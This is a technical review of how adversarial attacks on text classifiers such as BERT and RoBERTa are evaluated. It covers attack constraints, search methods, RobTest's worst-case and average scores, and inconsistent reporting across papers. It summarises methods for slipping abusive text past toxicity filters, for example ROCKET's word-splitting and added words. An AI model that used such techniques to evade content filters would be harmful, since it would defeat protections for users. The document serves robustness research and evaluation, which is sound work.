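The stricter limits block some good rewordings as well as bad ones. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, of which TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one. In one attempt where only TextFooler succeeded, it changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one, which changes the judgement. In another, it changed a "passable date film" to a "presentable" one, which arguably preserves the judgement. The 76-point fall on MR therefore does not measure how many TextFooler examples were invalid.

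### The genetic search comes out ahead

Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack, with success rates of 99.7% versus 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% versus 70.0% on SNLI. But the two attacks differed in their constraints as well as their search methods. The genetic attack required a word similarity of 0.75, which was stricter than TextFooler's threshold. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods under the same constraints, on 1,000 MR texts against BERT.

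| Constraints | Search method | Attack success (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeded more often under both sets of constraints, the reverse of what the original papers implied. Its 3.9-point lead under TextFooler's constraints is well outside sampling error, but its 1.4-point lead under the stricter ones could be due to chance. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's published advantage came from its looser constraints.

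The genetic search also used 42 times as many queries under the looser constraints and 164 times as many under the stricter ones, so a query budget could reverse the ranking again. TextDefender's cap of 50 queries per word would allow about 1,000 queries for a typical 20-word MR sentence, far below the genetic search's average.

### What different limits do to a comparison of defences

On IMDB, BERT has a clean accuracy of 90.9% and TFAdjusted has a success rate of 13.9%, so BERT's after-attack accuracy is about 78%. FreeLB++, the leading defence in TextDefender, scored 45.3% on the same data set under TextFooler. Both evaluations are targeted and use the same greedy search, but TFAdjusted's stricter limits on rewording can easily account for the 33-point gap, so the gap is not evidence that the undefended BERT is more robust.

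The definition of worst-case accuracy shows why. Suppose that every rewording allowed by a strict set of limits is also allowed by a loose set. A model g that withstands all the loose rewordings of a text must also withstand the strict ones, so

R_strict(g) ≥ R_loose(g).

Tightening the limits can thus raise a model's worst-case accuracy without any change to the model, and the increase may differ between models. If defence A scores higher under strict limits than defence B does under loose ones, the difference may come entirely from the limits. If A scores higher even though it was tested under looser limits than B, that is some evidence that A is more robust, but it is inconclusive because each measured score is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

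Stricter constraints also leave fewer adversarial examples for data augmentation. From 9,595 MR training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT with each set, using five random seeds, and attacked the retrained models. Neither set significantly improved robustness, whereas Jin and colleagues had found a modest improvement in a small trial. Robustness varied widely between seeds and training epochs, so the earlier improvement may have been luck if it came from a single model.

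### Do invalid texts make models look too weak?

Morris and colleagues conclude from TFAdjusted's low success rate that language models are relatively robust to synonym substitution when the rewording has to preserve meaning and grammar. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion using a different method in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*. They trained an anomaly detector to tell altered texts from originals, then required each attack to produce texts that the detector scored as more likely original than altered. On MR, this cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 80.5% to 35.2% and BERT-Attack's from 84.7% to 13.9%. With this constraint, TextFooler replaced BERT-Attack as the most successful of the three attacks they compared on all four data sets.

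However, a text can look abnormal to a detector and still have the same correct label. On MR, DeepWordBug's success rate fell the most, from 82.2% to 8.5%, although people can usually read its misspellings easily. The detector for TextFooler also flagged 18.9% of unaltered SST-2 sentences. The lower success rates describe a classifier protected by a detector better than the classifier alone.

Asking people to label the altered texts is a more direct test. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by nine word-based attacks. Participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a label different from the original. But they also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points.

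Participants gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which was not significantly below the 88.78% for unaltered texts. They did so for 55.4% of BAE's texts, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simple model turns these figures into an estimate of how many correct labels had changed. Let a be the share of texts that people label correctly and v the share of altered texts whose correct label has changed. With two possible labels, the share of altered texts that receive the original label is

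a(1 − v) + (1 − a)v.

When a is 0.888, v is about 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE. If rewording also made the texts harder to judge, the true shares are lower.

Removing 4% of TextFooler's successes would reduce its success rate on MR from 86.6% to about 83%, still far above TFAdjusted's 10.6%. The 4% estimate comes from a different victim model and a mix of reviews, but those differences can't easily explain such a wide gap. TextFooler's rewordings often damage the meaning of a review without changing whether it is positive or negative. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants rated them only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, though they usually chose the original label.

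An adversarial example is valid if the correct label stays the same, so most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment seem to be real classifier errors. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected most of the TextFooler examples they saw for SST-2, but AdvGLUE's transfer filter and four-vote rule made its test harsher. Invalid texts could lower after-attack accuracy much more for BAE and for tasks where a single word can change the answer.

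### Does an attack have to read naturally?

Readers may notice that a text has been altered even when its correct label stays the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants suspected a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. They argue that unnatural texts pose little threat when people read what the classifier lets through. For example, a phishing email full of odd words is unlikely to deceive its recipient.

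The 60.33% figure may be too high for typical attacks. The study sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, which could give heavily altered texts more weight than they have in an attack's normal output. Participants were more suspicious of texts with more changes, though the number of changes did not affect how well they labelled the texts.

The share of adversarial texts that people suspect also depends on how researchers ask the question. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, had people rate MR sentences from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). TextFooler's texts averaged 2.24, close to 2.05 for the originals. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of all the adversarial texts. If every rating above 1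 counts, they suspected 71%, but also 61% of the originals. Tonni and colleagues found BAE's texts more suspicious than TextFooler's, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found the reverse.

Grammar checkers are a poor substitute for human readers. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the adversarial texts, while participants who also saw the originals reported new errors in 40.6%. TFAdjusted's grammatical error rate of zero therefore means only that LanguageTool found no new errors.

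Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, question whether attackers need natural prose. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still be understood, and has no reason to hide the changes. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes and good prose. They also point out that a real attacker usually sees only whether a message got through, not the classifier's confidence.

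Their own attack, ROCKET, follows simple rules such as splitting a word with a space, changing a character or adding irrelevant words like "peace". On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, with only the predicted label available, it succeeded 72.4% of the time, averaging 18.5 queries. TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78.5 queries, partly because its search normally relies on confidence scores. Human judges gave ROCKET's toxic texts 1.98 out of 2 for preserving the harmful meaning and TextFooler's 0.87. On one set of spam emails, however, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% of the time, and no other attack exceeded 2.2%.

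The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both require the altered text to keep its label or its harmful message. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and that high-quality examples matter for training better models. Dyrmishi and colleagues say the right criteria depend on the attack scenario. A test that requires correct grammar and inconspicuous wording can overstate the robustness of a filter against abusive comments, because real attackers need neither. Without those requirements, a test of a phishing filter can understate robustness by counting emails that would fool the classifier but not the recipient.

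## RobTest: worst-case and average scores for the same model

Attackers also differ in how many times they can try. Someone posting abuse may send dozens of versions until one gets past the filter, while a customer who misspells a few words in a review sends it once. After-attack accuracy suits only the first case, because it counts a text as an error once the attack finds one version that fools the classifier. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents RobTest, a toolkit that scores the same model for both cases.

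### Four scores from two choices

RobTest has three modes for producing variants, which are altered versions of a text. Rule-based mode applies fixed rules without consulting the model. For typos, it deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats characters at random. Score-based mode hides each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence changes, then alters the words that affected it most. The third mode uses the model's gradients, but Chen and colleagues found no advantage in trials and left it out of their experiments.

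Worst-case scoring counts a text as correct only if the model labels every variant correctly, while average scoring gives credit for the fraction of variants labeled correctly. If the model labels 90 of a text's 100 variants correctly, the text adds 0.9 to the average count and nothing to the worst-case count.

The perturbation degree measures how heavily RobTest alters a text. For typos like those an attacker would make, it is the number of character edits divided by the number of characters. "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy" has about 50 characters, so a degree of 0.1 means about five edits.

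The table gives accuracy in per cent for RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two RoBERTa models tested, on SST-2 with these malicious typos. The test used 1,000 sentences, with at least 100 variants of each at every degree.

| Degree | Rules, average | Rules, worst case | Score-based, average | Score-based, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean text) | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
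| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |
| 0.4 | 60.6 | 0.2 | 51.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 56.9 | 0.1 | 48.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 5.8 |
| Final score | 82.7 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 49.8 |

At degree 0.1, the model's accuracy ranges from 13.5% to 84.5%, depending on whether the attack consults the model and whether scoring is average or worst-case. Consulting the model lowers accuracy from 84.5% to 60.0% under average scoring but raises it from 13.5% to 45.0% under worst-case scoring.

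Chen and colleagues argue that average scores are useful for comparing models under heavy perturbation, because most attacks push every model's worst-case score close to zero. But average scores have a floor too, because a model that can no longer classify the text will still be right some of the time by chance. With two labels, chance accuracy is about 50%, and both average columns end near that. On AG News, which has four labels, the rule-based average falls to 27.9% at degree 0.6, close to the 25% expected by chance.

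### Why blind tries can beat a guided search

Suppose each random variant of a text has a 5% chance of fooling the model, while a guided search finds a successful variant for half of all texts. If the random tries are independent, 100 of them will include at least one success for 99.4% of texts. The random variants look weak on average because the model labels 95% of them correctly, but together they fool it on almost twice as many texts as the guided search does.

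More generally, let p_i be the chance that one random variant of text i fools the model. The expected score when the model must withstand k independent tries on each of N texts is

A(k) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − p_i)^k.

With one try per text (k = 1), the worst-case score equals the average score. As k grows, it approaches the share of texts that no variant can break. Average and worst-case scoring are therefore two ends of one scale, and a worst-case score means little without the number of tries, which is at least easy to interpret. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes other measures between the two ends but warns that their settings are hard to choose or interpret.

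Some SST-2 sentences must be much harder to break than others, because 13.5% survived 100 tries at degree 0.1. If every sentence had the same 15.5% chance of failing on each independent try, practically none would have survived.

Chen and colleagues suggest that score-based attacks do worse here because they alter only certain important words, which limits the search. If changing those words doesn't flip the label, more tries at the same words may not help, whereas random typos keep changing new words. The gap between the average and worst-case scores fits this explanation. At degree 0.1, the worst-case score is 71 points below the average with rule-based variants but only 15 points below it with score-based ones. This would happen if the score-based variants of a text tend to succeed or fail together.

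That comparison is only approximate, because the two score-based figures may come from different variants. A worst-case score can't exceed the average over the same variants, yet on AG News at degree 0.1 the score-based worst case is 71.1% and the average is 65.2%.

Random tries can also beat guided search on images. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted small photographs to fool a classifier that was 92.62% accurate on the originals. A 200-step search that followed the gradient reduced accuracy to 62.69%, while taking the worst of ten random tries reduced it to 20.13%. Checking a full grid of 775 combinations of rotations and shifts reduced it to 2.80%. The model's error has many small peaks across these rotations and shifts, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on one of them. A greedy text attack can get stuck similarly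 because it never revisits a choice.

Guided search also helps little when the limits on rewording leave few options. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT on the MR reviews under strict similarity limits. The word-similarity limit alone left an average of only 0.72 permitted substitutes per word. Nine guided searches succeeded on 17.0% to 22.0% of texts, using between 30 and 2,659 queries on average. Repeated random substitution succeeded on 17.3% with 15 queries. This method still used the model's scores, keeping a substitution only if they moved in the right direction. A single random pass through the text, with the same rule for keeping changes, succeeded on 11.5%.

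The blind, rule-based variants don't always lower accuracy more than the score-based ones. Distraction, another RobTest perturbation, adds irrelevant material such as "True is not False" to the end of a text. On SST-2 at degree 0.1, RoBERTa-base's worst-case accuracy under distraction was 64.0% with rule-based variants and 41.0% with score-based ones. For synonyms, the rule-based variants gave the lower accuracy, 23.9% against 79.9%, a wider gap than for typos. The harder mode therefore depends on the perturbation, and the lower worst-case score is the tighter upper bound on robustness.

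Rule-based tries also need only the model's labels, so a defence that hides or distorts confidence can't stall them.

### The summary formula and its setting

To get one final score for each column, RobTest combines the results from the heaviest perturbation to the lightest. With θ_1 as the score at degree 0.6 and θ_7 as the score at degree 0.05, it sets V_1 = θ_1 and then calculates

V_t = βV_(t−1) + (1 − β)θ_t.

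Chen and colleagues use β = 0.5, so each step takes the midpoint between the running value and the next score. For the rule-based worst case, this gives:

| Degree | Score θ | Running value V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 7.34 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 21.42 |

The result rounds to the published 21.4. The scores at degrees 0.05 and 0.1, which carry half and a quarter of the weight respectively, contribute 21.1 of the 21.4 points.

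The formula gives more weight to light perturbations because heavy ones more often make a text unreadable or change its meaning. Human annotators accepted 94% of successful malicious typo texts at degree 0.1 but only 26% at degree 0.3. For synonyms, they accepted just 32% at degree 0.1, yet the formula uses the same weights for typos and synonyms.

The paper's advice on choosing β is backwards. It says that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily perturbed texts, which it calls essential for high-stakes uses. But in the formula, the lightest perturbation has weight 1 − β, so a smaller β gives it more weight. The final score in this example would be 33.2 with β = 0.1 and 5.0 with β = 0.9. Someone who followed the advice for a high-stakes system would choose a small β and get a higher score, which would make the model look more robust.

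The published final scores also differ slightly from what the formula gives. On AG News, RoBERTa-base's rule-based average under changed word endings is 94.6% or 94.7% at every degree from 0.05 to 0.6, yet its final score is 94.0, lower than any of the numbers it combines. This score and the final scores in the typo table are consistent with a calculation that starts from zero instead of θ_1. Starting from zero lowers the score by less than one point when β = 0.5, but when β = 0.9, a model with perfect accuracy at every degree would score only 52.2.

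### When each score is useful

Worst-case scoring fits an attacker who can send many versions of a text and needs only one to succeed. The 13.5% score at degree 0.1 applies to an attacker who can make about 100 attempts but sees no confidence scores. If a service blocks an account after five rejected messages, a score with k = 5 would describe the threat better. Researchers could estimate that score from the same 100 results per text.

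Average scoring fits ordinary noisy input, since most users write a text once and don't choose their mistakes to fool a classifier. But the 84.5% in the table is too low for these users, because it comes from typos meant to imitate an attacker's. RobTest has a milder setting for ordinary users, which makes one change in each affected word and measures the degree of noise by the share of words affected. With one word in ten misspelled, RoBERTa-base's rule-based average on SST-2 was 93.4%, 1.9 points below its accuracy on clean text. The worst case over the same kind of typos was 54.3%.

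The score-based average has a narrower use. It could describe an attacker who has studied a copy of the model but can submit only one text to the real system. It doesn't describe ordinary typos, which don't concentrate on the words that a classifier relies on most, or a persistent attacker, who would try more than once.

Researchers now use a similar pair of scores for language models that answer questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and measured both average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. The paraphrases were not designed to cause errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 was 76.3% accurate on the original questions and averaged 73.7% across wordings. Yet for 21% of the questions, the answer's grade changed with the wording, so a small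 change in the average can hide many unstable answers.

The number of tries also affects the score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions to which models gave a consistent answer fell steadily as the number of paraphrases rose to five. So a score based on five paraphrases is not comparable with one based on 100 variants.

The choice of score can affect which model looks more robust. Chen and colleagues found RoBERTa-large more robust than RoBERTa-base to every perturbation on SST-2. For malicious typos on Jigsaw, a set of online comments used to test toxicity detection, RoBERTa-base has the higher final score on the rule-based average (84.0 to 83.4), the rule-based worst case (40.5 to 39.3) and the score-based average (76.3 to 75.3), but RoBERTa-large has the higher score-based worst case (66.2 to 64.0). These gaps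 are small enough to be due to chance, so reporting only one of the four scores could make one model look clearly more robust when there may be no real difference.

### Beyond one attack or one fixed set

Chen and colleagues object that a single attack or a fixed set of difficult texts measures only a few aspects of a model's robustness. Their results support this for single attacks. On SST-2 at degree 0.1, RoBERTa-base's rule-based worst-case accuracy was 88.8% when RobTest changed word endings and 13.5% when it added malicious typos. The objection is less convincing for a fixed set as varied as AdvGLUE. The greater weakness of AdvGLUE is that its texts are not the result of a search for each new model's errors.

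Rule-based variants partly overcome that weakness without targeting a particular model. Researchers could generate 100 variants per text once and test every model on this static set. No model would be at a disadvantage, because no model was used to choose the texts. Worst-case scoring would still reflect each model's own failures, since the variant that makes a text count as wrong could differ from model to model.

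RobTest nevertheless leaves much to the user's judgement. It covers eight kinds of perturbation:

- typos, lookalike characters and sound-alike spellings;
- synonyms, substitutes chosen from context and changed word endings;
- changed syntax and added distractions.

RobTest reports the scores side by side on a radar chart, so the user has to decide which ones matter for a given system. The user must also choose the access mode, the scoring method and β. Chen and colleagues call their weighting by degree an approximate solution and suggest that human validity ratings could supply better weights.

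The default settings also affect the result. THUNLP's *RobTest*, the code page from Tsinghua University's language-processing group, lets users set the number of variants per text and gives a default range of degrees from 0.1 to 0.6. The published scores also include 0.05, which carries half the weight. Without it, the same model's final score in the worked example would fall from 21.4 to 7.3.

Two teams may also implement the same perturbation differently. *perturber* (2026) presents a service with standard definitions of 68 perturbations, because small differences between implementations make robustness scores from separate studies hard to compare. With shared definitions, users would agree on what counts as a typo, but they would still have to decide how many typos to add and how many tries to allow.

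## What papers report and what a fair comparison requires

To compare two after-attack accuracies, a reader has to know which model the attack searched against, which rewordings it could use and how many tries it had. Recent papers often leave out at least one of these. The evidence below is from seven papers from 2025 and 2026 that attack or defend text classifiers. This small sample can show how reporting varies, but not how common each practice is.

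### Seven papers from 2025 and 2026

Two of the seven papers appeared earlier in this report. In one, Wang, Xiao and colleagues proposed the defence PURE, and in the other, Gidatkar and colleagues attacked three undefended models.

- Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, propose GBM, a training penalty on how far a small change in the input could move the model's output.
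- Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, present an attack on services that return only a label.
- Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm.
- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, train a detector of machine-written text together with an attacker. They call the detector GREATER-D and the attacker GREATER-A.
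- Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, a teaching study, attack an image classifier and make preset edits to spam messages.

The table records what the main text of each paper states. For Hummel and colleagues it covers the text experiment only.

| Paper | Protocol | Rivals' figures | Toolkit | Constraints | Query budget | Texts attacked | Seeds, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
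| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | New attack on each defence (implied) | Mostly rerun | TextAttack, no version | Library defaults | Not stated | Whole test sets | Not stated |
| Bouri and Saoud | Unclear | Apparently copied for BERT | TextAttack and OpenAttack, no versions | 8 neighbours per word; TextFooler defaults for BERT | Not stated | 1,000; 500 for BERT | Not stated |
| Guo and colleagues | New attack on each model | Rerun | Models from TextAttack | Same part of speech | Three per data set, from 50 to 1,000 | 500 per data set | Not stated |
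| Gidatkar and colleagues | New attack on each model | None | PromptBench, no version | Not stated | Not stated | 100 or 20 | Not stated |
| Singh and colleagues | New attack on each model | Rerun | TextAttack, no version | Stop words protected, no similarity limit | 30 generations | Test sets | Not stated |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Preset edits and new attacks, averaged together | Rerun (implied) | Not stated | Same part of speech for GREATER-A; not stated for the other attacks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
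| Hummel and colleagues | Preset edits, no search | None | No attack toolkit | Fixed list of edits | Not applicable | A few messages | One fixed seed |

None of the seven papers labels its protocol static or targeted. Readers can usually tell which was used, because a separate query count for each model implies a separate attack on each. They can't tell for GBM, the defence with the highest score in the sample (90.6% on IMDB).

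### Copied figures

Bouri and Saoud list that 90.6% alongside figures for eleven other defences of BERT, but don't state whether they ran those defences themselves. Many of the figures match those Li, Xu and colleagues published in TextDefender in 2021. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, both in per cent.

| Defence | TextDefender, 2021 | Bouri and Saoud, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
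| None | 92.1, 10.3 | 92.1, 10.3 |
| MixADA | 91.9, 19.0 | 91.9, 19.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2, 45.3 | 93.2, 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 93.0, 29.4 | 93.0, 29.0 |
| RanMASK | 92.3, 22.0 | 93.2, 22.0 |
| SAFER | 91.5, 39.5 | 93.5, 9.5 |

Two independent rounds of training and attack would be very unlikely to agree to a decimal place on three models, so these rows were almost certainly copied, perhaps via another paper. The last two rows contain what look like copying errors. RanMASK's clean accuracy has two digits swapped, and SAFER's after-attack accuracy seems to be missing its first digit. As printed, SAFER ranks below the undefended model.

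A result copied from another paper depends on the attack limits used there. TextDefender let TextFooler change at most 10% of the words in a review, while Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's own settings, which have no such cap.

Reusing results is sometimes harmless. On the paraphrase data set MRPC, Wang, Xiao and colleagues report the same results as Wang and Lin's benchmark for undefended BERT and for the defenses PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT. The results match to two decimals under both attacks that the papers share. They probably come from the same runs, since the two papers have the same lead author.

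The two papers report different figures on SST-2 and MR, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary when a team repeats an experiment. For five models (the undefended BERT, PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT and ALS), accuracy under TextFooler differed by 0.3 to 4.3 points between the papers. This was enough to change the ranking of the defences on MR, where PGD beat ALS by 1.8 points in the benchmark but trailed it by 4.0 in the later paper. PURE's 12.3-point lead over ALS on SST-2 (30.37% to 18.07%) is much larger than these differences.

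When researchers rerun every rival defence, some of the reruns may fail. Islam, Serra and Jajodia (2024), in *GenFighter*, reproduced earlier defences from public code. Their RoBERTa with FreeLB++ classified only 33.37% of unaltered AG News items correctly, when guessing would get 25%. They published the number and left FreeLB++ out of their comparison on that data set. If they had reported only accuracy under attack, which was 6.7% for TextFooler, readers might have blamed the defence for a failed training run.

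### One paper with both protocols

Islam and colleagues' GenFighter paper is a year too old for the sample, but it is a rare paper that reports both static and targeted scores for the same defences. GenFighter paraphrases a suspicious text until it resembles the training data, then combines the classifications of several paraphrases. The paper also tests Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling below a set level, and RMLM, which corrupts and then repairs each text before classifying it. For the targeted scores, Islam and colleagues ran a new attack against each defended RoBERTa. For the static scores, which they present as a test of transfer, they gave each defended model the adversarial texts made against the undefended RoBERTa.

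In the table, each cell for a defence gives the targeted accuracy and then the static accuracy, in per cent. The undefended model has one score because it is the victim model used to generate the static examples, so its targeted and static accuracies are the same.

| Data set, attack | Undefended | Flooding-X | RMLM | GenFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 54.9 | 55.7, 61.4 | 67.8, 80.7 | 78.3, 84.2 |
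| AG News, TextFooler | 49.6 | 49.5, 66.8 | 76.3, 83.8 | 79.7, 87.4 |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 58.3 | 58.9, 63.8 | 44.4, 70.7 | 65.8, 75.9 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 35.2 | 37.3, 40.5 | 45.1, 53.6 | 51.2, 56.3 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 33.6 | 35.7, 53.7 | 58.7, 55.8 | 60.9, 61.3 |
| SST-2, BERT-Attack | 25.9 | 19.7, 34.6 | 19.4, 48.7 | 27.6, 50.4 |

Every defence beats the undefended model in every row on the static texts, but under targeted attack the undefended model does better in four of the eighteen comparisons. Against BERT-Attack on AG News, RMLM gains 12.4 points by the static measure and loses 13.9 by the targeted one. Against TextFooler on the same dataset, Flooding-X gains 17.2 points by the static measure and loses 0.1 by the targeted one. If a paper printed only one of these columns without naming the protocol, readers could not tell a useful defence from a harmful one.

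### What TextAttack and OpenAttack settle

The TextAttack and OpenAttack libraries save researchers from writing each attack themselves. A TextAttack recipe specifies where substitutes come from, which constraints they must meet and how the search proceeds, so two teams that run the same recipe in the same version use the same attack. OpenAttack supplies ready-made attacks and evaluation code.

The libraries leave the user to choose the model to search against, the texts, the query budget, the number of training runs, and whether an ensemble reveals votes or averaged scores. Users can also change a recipe's default settings without renaming the attack.

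The same attack can differ in strength between libraries. On SST-2, Islam and colleagues report an after-attack accuracy of 26.3% for an undefended BERT under OpenAttack's TextFooler, while Wang, Xiao and colleagues report 6.32% under TextAttack's. The two models had almost equal clean accuracy, at 91.71% and 92.09%. The OpenAttack version made an average of 61 queries per text, and the TextAttack version made 87. Nobody has isolated the cause, which could be the default settings, the training or both.

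Islam and colleagues' undefended BERT scores 27.6 points higher than TextDefender's on AG News (46.7% against 19.1%) but 1.5 points lower on IMDB (8.8% against 10.3%), so no constant correction would make the two sets of results match. TextDefender also used its own attack limits, which further complicates the comparison. It therefore matters that Bouri and Saoud name both libraries without stating which attack came from which.

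TextAttack also offers little support for attacks published after 2021, according to Wang, Xiao and colleagues, who chose three from 2018 and 2019. A defence published in 2025 may therefore have been tested only against older attacks.

Running two attacks in the same library doesn't make them comparable if their constraints differ. Singh and colleagues built GAversary inside TextAttack and compared it with BAE and A2T, an attack that uses gradients to choose which words to change. On MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.24% to 36.49% under BAE, 59.76% under A2T and 19.51% under GAversary. But GAversary has no limit on similarity or part of speech, and it changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T. Morris and colleagues found in 2020 that looser constraints explained TextFooler's published lead over an older genetic attack, and they may also explain GAversary's lead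 here. Running GAversary's search under BAE's constraints would show whether they do. This would be harder because the paper gives the population size as 60 in the text and 20 in the table of settings.

The query budget can matter as much as the constraints, so readers need to know it to interpret an after-attack accuracy. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR with limits of 50, 100 and 150 queries per text, and its success rates were 13.69%, 51.87% and 73.24%, respectively. For a model with a clean accuracy of 84%, those rates would mean after-attack accuracies of about 73%, 40% and 22%.

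### Four numbers

Many papers on defences now report clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy, attack success rate and average queries. TextDefender reported all four in 2021, as did Islam and colleagues in 2024, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues cite papers from 2023 and 2024 as their model for doing so. TextAttack includes the same four in its printed summary, which has probably helped the practice spread.

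In the sample, only the papers by Wang, Xiao and colleagues and by Gidatkar and colleagues report all four measures: accuracy before the attack, accuracy after it, success rate and number of queries. Singh and colleagues omit the success rate, which readers can calculate from the two accuracies. Bouri and Saoud report the two accuracies. In their main results, Li, Zhang and colleagues report success rates and queries, and Guo and colleagues report success rates at fixed budgets.

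Any two of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate determine the third, so reporting all three gives less information than it seems to, but it helps catch mistakes. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give PURE's clean accuracy on SST-2 as 90.88% in one table and 91.76% in another. They report an accuracy of 30.37% under TextFooler and a success rate of 66.59%. Since 1 − 30.37/90.88 is 66.6% and 1 − 30.37/91.76 is 66.9%, the reported success rate matches a clean accuracy of 90.88%.

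The query count measures how much work an attack takes. A high count doesn't mean the model needs extra computation to classify an ordinary text. Gidatkar and colleagues misread the count when they conclude, from BERT-Attack's 240 queries per attempt, that RoBERTa's robustness requires a lot of computation.

Readers also cannot tell from the four numbers how little evidence may support them. The same study reports a success rate of 0% against RoBERTa and describes the model as perfectly robust. RoBERTa had already misclassified 13 of the 20 texts before the attack, so the 0% is based on only seven attempts. If the true success rate were 35%, all seven would still fail about one time in twenty. The study also tested the models on different tasks, with BERT classifying film reviews and RoBERTa answering questions.

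Certified accuracy needs a separate column from after-attack accuracy. It is the share of texts for which a proof rules out any successful rewording, so it is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas after-attack accuracy is an upper bound. Bouri and Saoud write in their introduction that GBM reaches 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points above an older certified method. In their results, however, 84.3% and 67.6% are the two methods' accuracies under PSO, an attack that searches with a swarm of candidate texts. The 84.3% is therefore accuracy after one attack and does not guarantee accuracy against others.

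Averages over several attacks can also mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that GREATER-D's average attack success rate is 5.53%, which is 0.67 percentage points below that of the best rival, OUTFOX. GREATER-D's average covers eleven kinds of preset edit, made without searching against the detector, and six attacks that do search against it. OUTFOX's average covers only the preset edits, because the language model behind it is closed to the other attacks. On the preset edits alone, GREATER-D's rate is 1.78% and OUTFOX's is 6.20%, a difference of 4.42 points. Averaging over different sets of attacks hid most of GREATER-D's advantage here, but in another paper it could just as easily make a defence look better than its rivals when it isn't.

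### How image classification handles the same problem

The study by Hummel and colleagues shows the difference between image and text attacks. For images of handwritten digits, they state the maximum change per pixel, the step size, the number of steps and the seeds. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a maximum change of 0.15, the PGD attack cut accuracy from 98.63% to 32.47%. Accuracy ranged from 32.36% to 32.54% over five random starts. For text, they applied a fixed series of misspellings, spaces and a polite closing phrase to a few messages, and there is no comparable number for the strength of those edits.

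A precisely reported test can still be an easy one. The same study tried a defence that rounds pixel values to 16 levels, and accuracy rose by 14.1 to 14.6 points across the five starts. The images came from an attack on the undefended classifier, so this is a static gain. An attack that took the rounding into account might remove the gain. The authors present the defence only as an illustration.

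Image researchers have a shared benchmark, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). It fixes the data and the permitted change; in its best-known ranking, no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning for each model, and counts an image as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. The standard ranking is meant for defences that are deterministic and have usable gradients, because other defences can keep the attacks from making progress. If someone breaks a listed model with an adaptive attack, the ranking can record the lower accuracy.

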